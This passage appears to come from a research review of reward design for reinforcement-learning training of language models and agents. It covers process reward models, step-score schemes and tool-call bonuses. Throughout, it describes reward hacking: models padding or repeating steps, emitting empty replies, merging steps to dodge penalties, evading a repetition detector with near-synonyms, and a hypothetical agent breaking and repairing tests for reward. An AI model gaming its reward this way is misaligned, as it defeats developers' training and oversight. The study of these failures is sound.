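With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.98 receives a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.12 receives −0.68. Forty steps like "Step ready" would now reduce the model's total reward by 27.2. Like other schemes that keep every intermediate reward at or below zero, Clip has the weakness that a model can avoid penalties by stopping early. The reward of 5 for a correct answer counteracts this incentive.

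Delta subtracts the next step's score from the present one. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

score of step k − score of step k + 1, for every step before the last two;
score of step K − 1, for the second-to-last step;
0, for the last step.

Suppose a four-step solution has the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. The second and third scores cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the fourth is not used. If the model inserts 40 harmless steps after the second, the sum is still 0.9.

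Delta takes these differences in the opposite direction from potential-based shaping. The rewards from step k onwards add up to the score of step k plus the reward for the answer. This total equals the return with γ = 0 for the PRM scores and γ = 1 for the answer. Knox and Stone's short-sighted agents avoided loops of praise in a similar way. A Delta-trained model may still choose a step because it scores well, but it no longer gains reward just by adding steps after it.

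Simpler remedies did worse. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution in three ways, with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the last sentence. Under a fixed penalty per step, all three versions still earned a higher return than the original once they had enough padding. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps failed with copies of the last sentence. When they rescaled the scores with a standard normalization, accuracy fell from 29.66 per cent after two passes to 12.36 per cent after five.

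Across six models, training with Clip and Delta together changed MATH accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points compared with rewarding only correct answers. Clip and Delta removed the harm, but the PRM then improved accuracy little. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether a better PRM would help a larger model more.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* warns that models often repeat early steps to "farm" partial credit, and it penalizes this directly. The PRM flags circular reasoning, and a flagged response loses 0.3 if it misses the exact answer. Repetition would still be worthwhile if it raised the partial credit by more than 0.3, or if the PRM didn't flag it.

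### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When developers use a process reward model (PRM) to choose among finished solutions, they usually rank each solution by its lowest step score, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole solution. Cheng and colleagues noticed that training used the sum of the step scores instead. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0.

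They implement this by multiplying each step's score by a weight and then adding up the results as usual. The weight for step i is

exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)],

where rᵢ is the step's score and T is a small number, 0.1 in most of their experiments. The lowest score gets nearly all the weight. If 40 steps all score 0.8, each gets a weight of 1/40, so together they earn 0.8, the same as five such steps. A correct answer worth 1 is then enough to make the short solution better.

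The process reward model can give negative scores. In one attempt from training, the first three steps plan a solution and the next six carry it out, with several mistakes. The scores for the plan add up to 2.71, but those for the whole attempt add up to only 2.54. Training on the sum therefore made the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely. The language model learned to describe how it would solve a problem without doing any calculations.

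Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. In the mixed scheme, the program checked the final answer for only a tenth of the problems.

| Reward in training | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| PRM only | About 30% | 49.3% |
| PRM and some checked answers | About 30% | 53.3% |

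The model scored 39.5 per cent before training and 48.3 per cent after training with checked answers alone. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, both versions collapsed at training step 25, and the figures in the table are from step 80. When the reward was the lowest step score, the model reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30 per cent as many training steps as with checked answers.

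The mixed scheme's lead of 5 points over checked answers is less solid than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixed scheme scored 82.5 per cent and checked answers gave 60 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, which makes unstable methods look better than they are. But the mixed scheme also led on the other two models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

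Using the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response removes the reward for length but still favors stopping before a likely mistake. In the nine-step attempt, the plan alone has a lowest score of 0.75, while the whole attempt has a lowest score of −0.70. A model that is likely to make a mistake therefore scores higher by writing only the plan. Extra steps can lower the minimum but never raise it, which favors very short responses.

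Something similar happened when Cheng and colleagues used only the PRM. Around step 270, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. They attribute this to the PRM, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows, and so gives these empty remarks high scores. The same failure occurred in every experiment without checked answers. In another version, an unsuitable baseline penalized solutions with more steps. The program used blank lines to separate steps, so the model stopped writing blank lines and put its whole solution into one step.

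Repetition also returned in a different form in a run that doubled the weight of the process rewards. The model produced long, repetitive responses that happened to end with the right answer. The checking program marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried treating such responses as wrong, but the model switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which their detector missed. The checking program had accidentally reinforced the repetition. The model was not accumulating reward by repeating itself, because the minimum gives no reward for extra steps.

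*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports that training collapsed after 30 steps when the researchers added a PRM's score at each turn of a conversation between models. This fits the pattern in Cheng and colleagues' runs, but a collapse can have other causes, so the timing alone doesn't establish that the models were padding.

### Checking every step but paying once

Rahman and colleagues obtained better results with a PRM by changing how they turned its judgements into rewards. Their PRM explains in words whether each step is correct, then judges the whole solution. They trained it without known answers, using labels from a larger model that checked every solution 16 times. Each step was labelled correct or incorrect according to the majority of those checks.

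They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model averaged 47.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent after training with checked answers and 34.5 per cent before either kind of training. Training with a version of the PRM that gave no explanations raised the average to only 44.1 per cent, so the explanations seem to have helped.

In this set-up, the model receives one reward per solution, 1 or 0, based on the PRM's final verdict. The PRM reads every step, but the model gets no extra reward for adding steps. The result is good evidence that checking the reasoning can help, though it does not support adding up step scores.

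Rahman and colleagues also tested a reward of 0.4 × (share of steps that are correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict). Averaging limits the gain from padding but doesn't remove it. A wrong solution with three correct steps out of five earns 0.24. If the model adds 35 harmless steps, 38 of 40 are correct and the reward rises to 0.38. Padding a wrong solution can't earn more than a fully correct solution, which earns 1, but a model that can't solve the problem can still raise its reward by padding. *rePIRL* (2026) also limits padding by using an average instead of a sum, but does so when training the PRM itself.

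### Agents that call tools

In longer tasks, a language model acts as an agent. In each turn, it calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) argues that a single reward for a whole run gives the agent too little information about which turns helped, and proposes rewards for individual turns.

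Rewarding individual turns can work. *RSPO* (2026) uses turn rewards to guide exploration in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, but updates the final policy only with the reward for completing the task. Its success rate was 5.7 per cent higher than that of GRPO, a common training algorithm, and 8.6 per cent higher than PPO's. An agent could still waste some exploration by repeating actions to collect turn rewards, but the final policy would get no reward for the repetition.

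The simplest turn reward is given for every tool call, and agents respond by making too many. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to use image tools in two stages, with rewards for tool use only in the first. When the researchers rewarded every call in that stage, useful or not, the model made very many calls, many of them redundant. When they rewarded only calls that affected the answer, it made few and explored too little. Their full method combined the two rewards and led to about three to five calls per problem in the second stage, while a model trained only for correct answers stayed near one.

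A bonus that an agent can earn only once has a milder effect. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus for runs that use tools successfully and end in a correct answer. The share of runs with at least one tool call rose from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent, including runs where a tool added little, and accuracy improved only marginally.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the clearest case of repetition. The researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques of other models' answers that resembled those of human reviewers. Late in training, the model repeated the same critique again and again. Its responses became very long, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for final judgements fell. The researchers changed the program that compared critiques so that it checked for repeated arguments first. An earlier version of the reward had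 counted only how many of the human reviewers' points the model covered, and the model had written far too many critiques.

Tool calls can also multiply without any reward for them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a reward only for correct answers and a limit of 16 tool turns. The average number of turns still rose from 2.2 to 6.8. The reward did not penalize extra calls, so any habit that sometimes helped could spread. An increase in tool calls after a developer adds a bonus is therefore weak evidence of a loop unless the developer compares the model with one trained without the bonus.

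### Limits, differences and rewards only at the end

The easiest protection is to cap the total reward for intermediate steps. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives an agent 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0.1 for each turn with a valid tool call, with the tool-call reward capped at 1. The researchers added the cap to stop the agent from repeating meaningless calls. A failed run with ten calls totals 0, which is less than the 1 for a successful run with no calls. In a task that needs three calls, the agent still gains by making ten, but further calls add no reward.

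*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a penalty instead of a positive reward. A second language model judges whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent loses reward for unnecessary ones. The researchers give no reward for necessary calls so that the agent has no reason to seek them out.

Other designs reward changes in progress. Chen and colleagues, whose incremental scheme for visual tasks appeared earlier, prove that without discounting this is the only kind of progress reward that earns nothing on every loop. Let F(x, y) be the reward for moving from progress x to progress y. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) must be 0. Going from 0 to x and back is also a loop, so F(x, 0) = −F(0, x). Finally, going from 0 to x, then to y and back to 0 must total zero, which gives

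F(x, y) = F(0, y) − F(0, x).

This is a difference in potential, with Φ(x) = F(0, x).

*CIGPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that read documents. After each turn, a frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer given everything read so far, and the agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability. If reading raises the probability from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the rewards add up to log 50, or about 3.9, whether the agent takes three turns or thirty. *TSPO* (2026) works more like a one-time checkpoint, because its rewards for search agents depend on when the correct answer first appears.

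*Tev* (2026) uses changes in a potential as rewards, and the potential equals 1 only when a run passes the final test. The potential doesn't return to 0 at the end, so a failed run keeps credit for partial progress. The researchers deliberately give up the guarantee that Ng and colleagues proved, because they want a near miss to earn more than a hopeless attempt. Any run that passes still earns more than any run that fails.

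*SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards a software agent for changes in a potential that rises when the agent finds relevant files or repairs tests. The researchers write that such differences "naturally prevent reward hacking", but they also limit how much a single step can gain or lose from test results. This limit can let an agent gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing tests. If each test is worth 0.1 and no step can lose more than 0.5, an agent that breaks ten tests at once loses 0.5, then gains 1.0 by repairing them one at a time. Whether this could happen in practice depends on the limits and on how many tests one edit can break.

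Some researchers avoid intermediate rewards. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, partly so that an agent can't earn anything for the form of its tool calls. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that bonuses for particular patterns of action can change the best policy, and its experiments reward only the final result. These agents can't fall into a loop of small rewards, but they still have to learn from a reward they rarely reach.

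### Longer tasks

METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. No study appears to have measured how often agents get stuck repeatedly collecting intermediate rewards as tasks get longer.

Uncapped rewards seem riskier in longer tasks. If the tool reward in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* had no cap, 20 extra calls would earn as much as the difference between success and failure. An agent limited to 16 turns could not make that many calls. An agent with 1,000 turns could collect a reward of 100 from tool calls, and success would add only 2.
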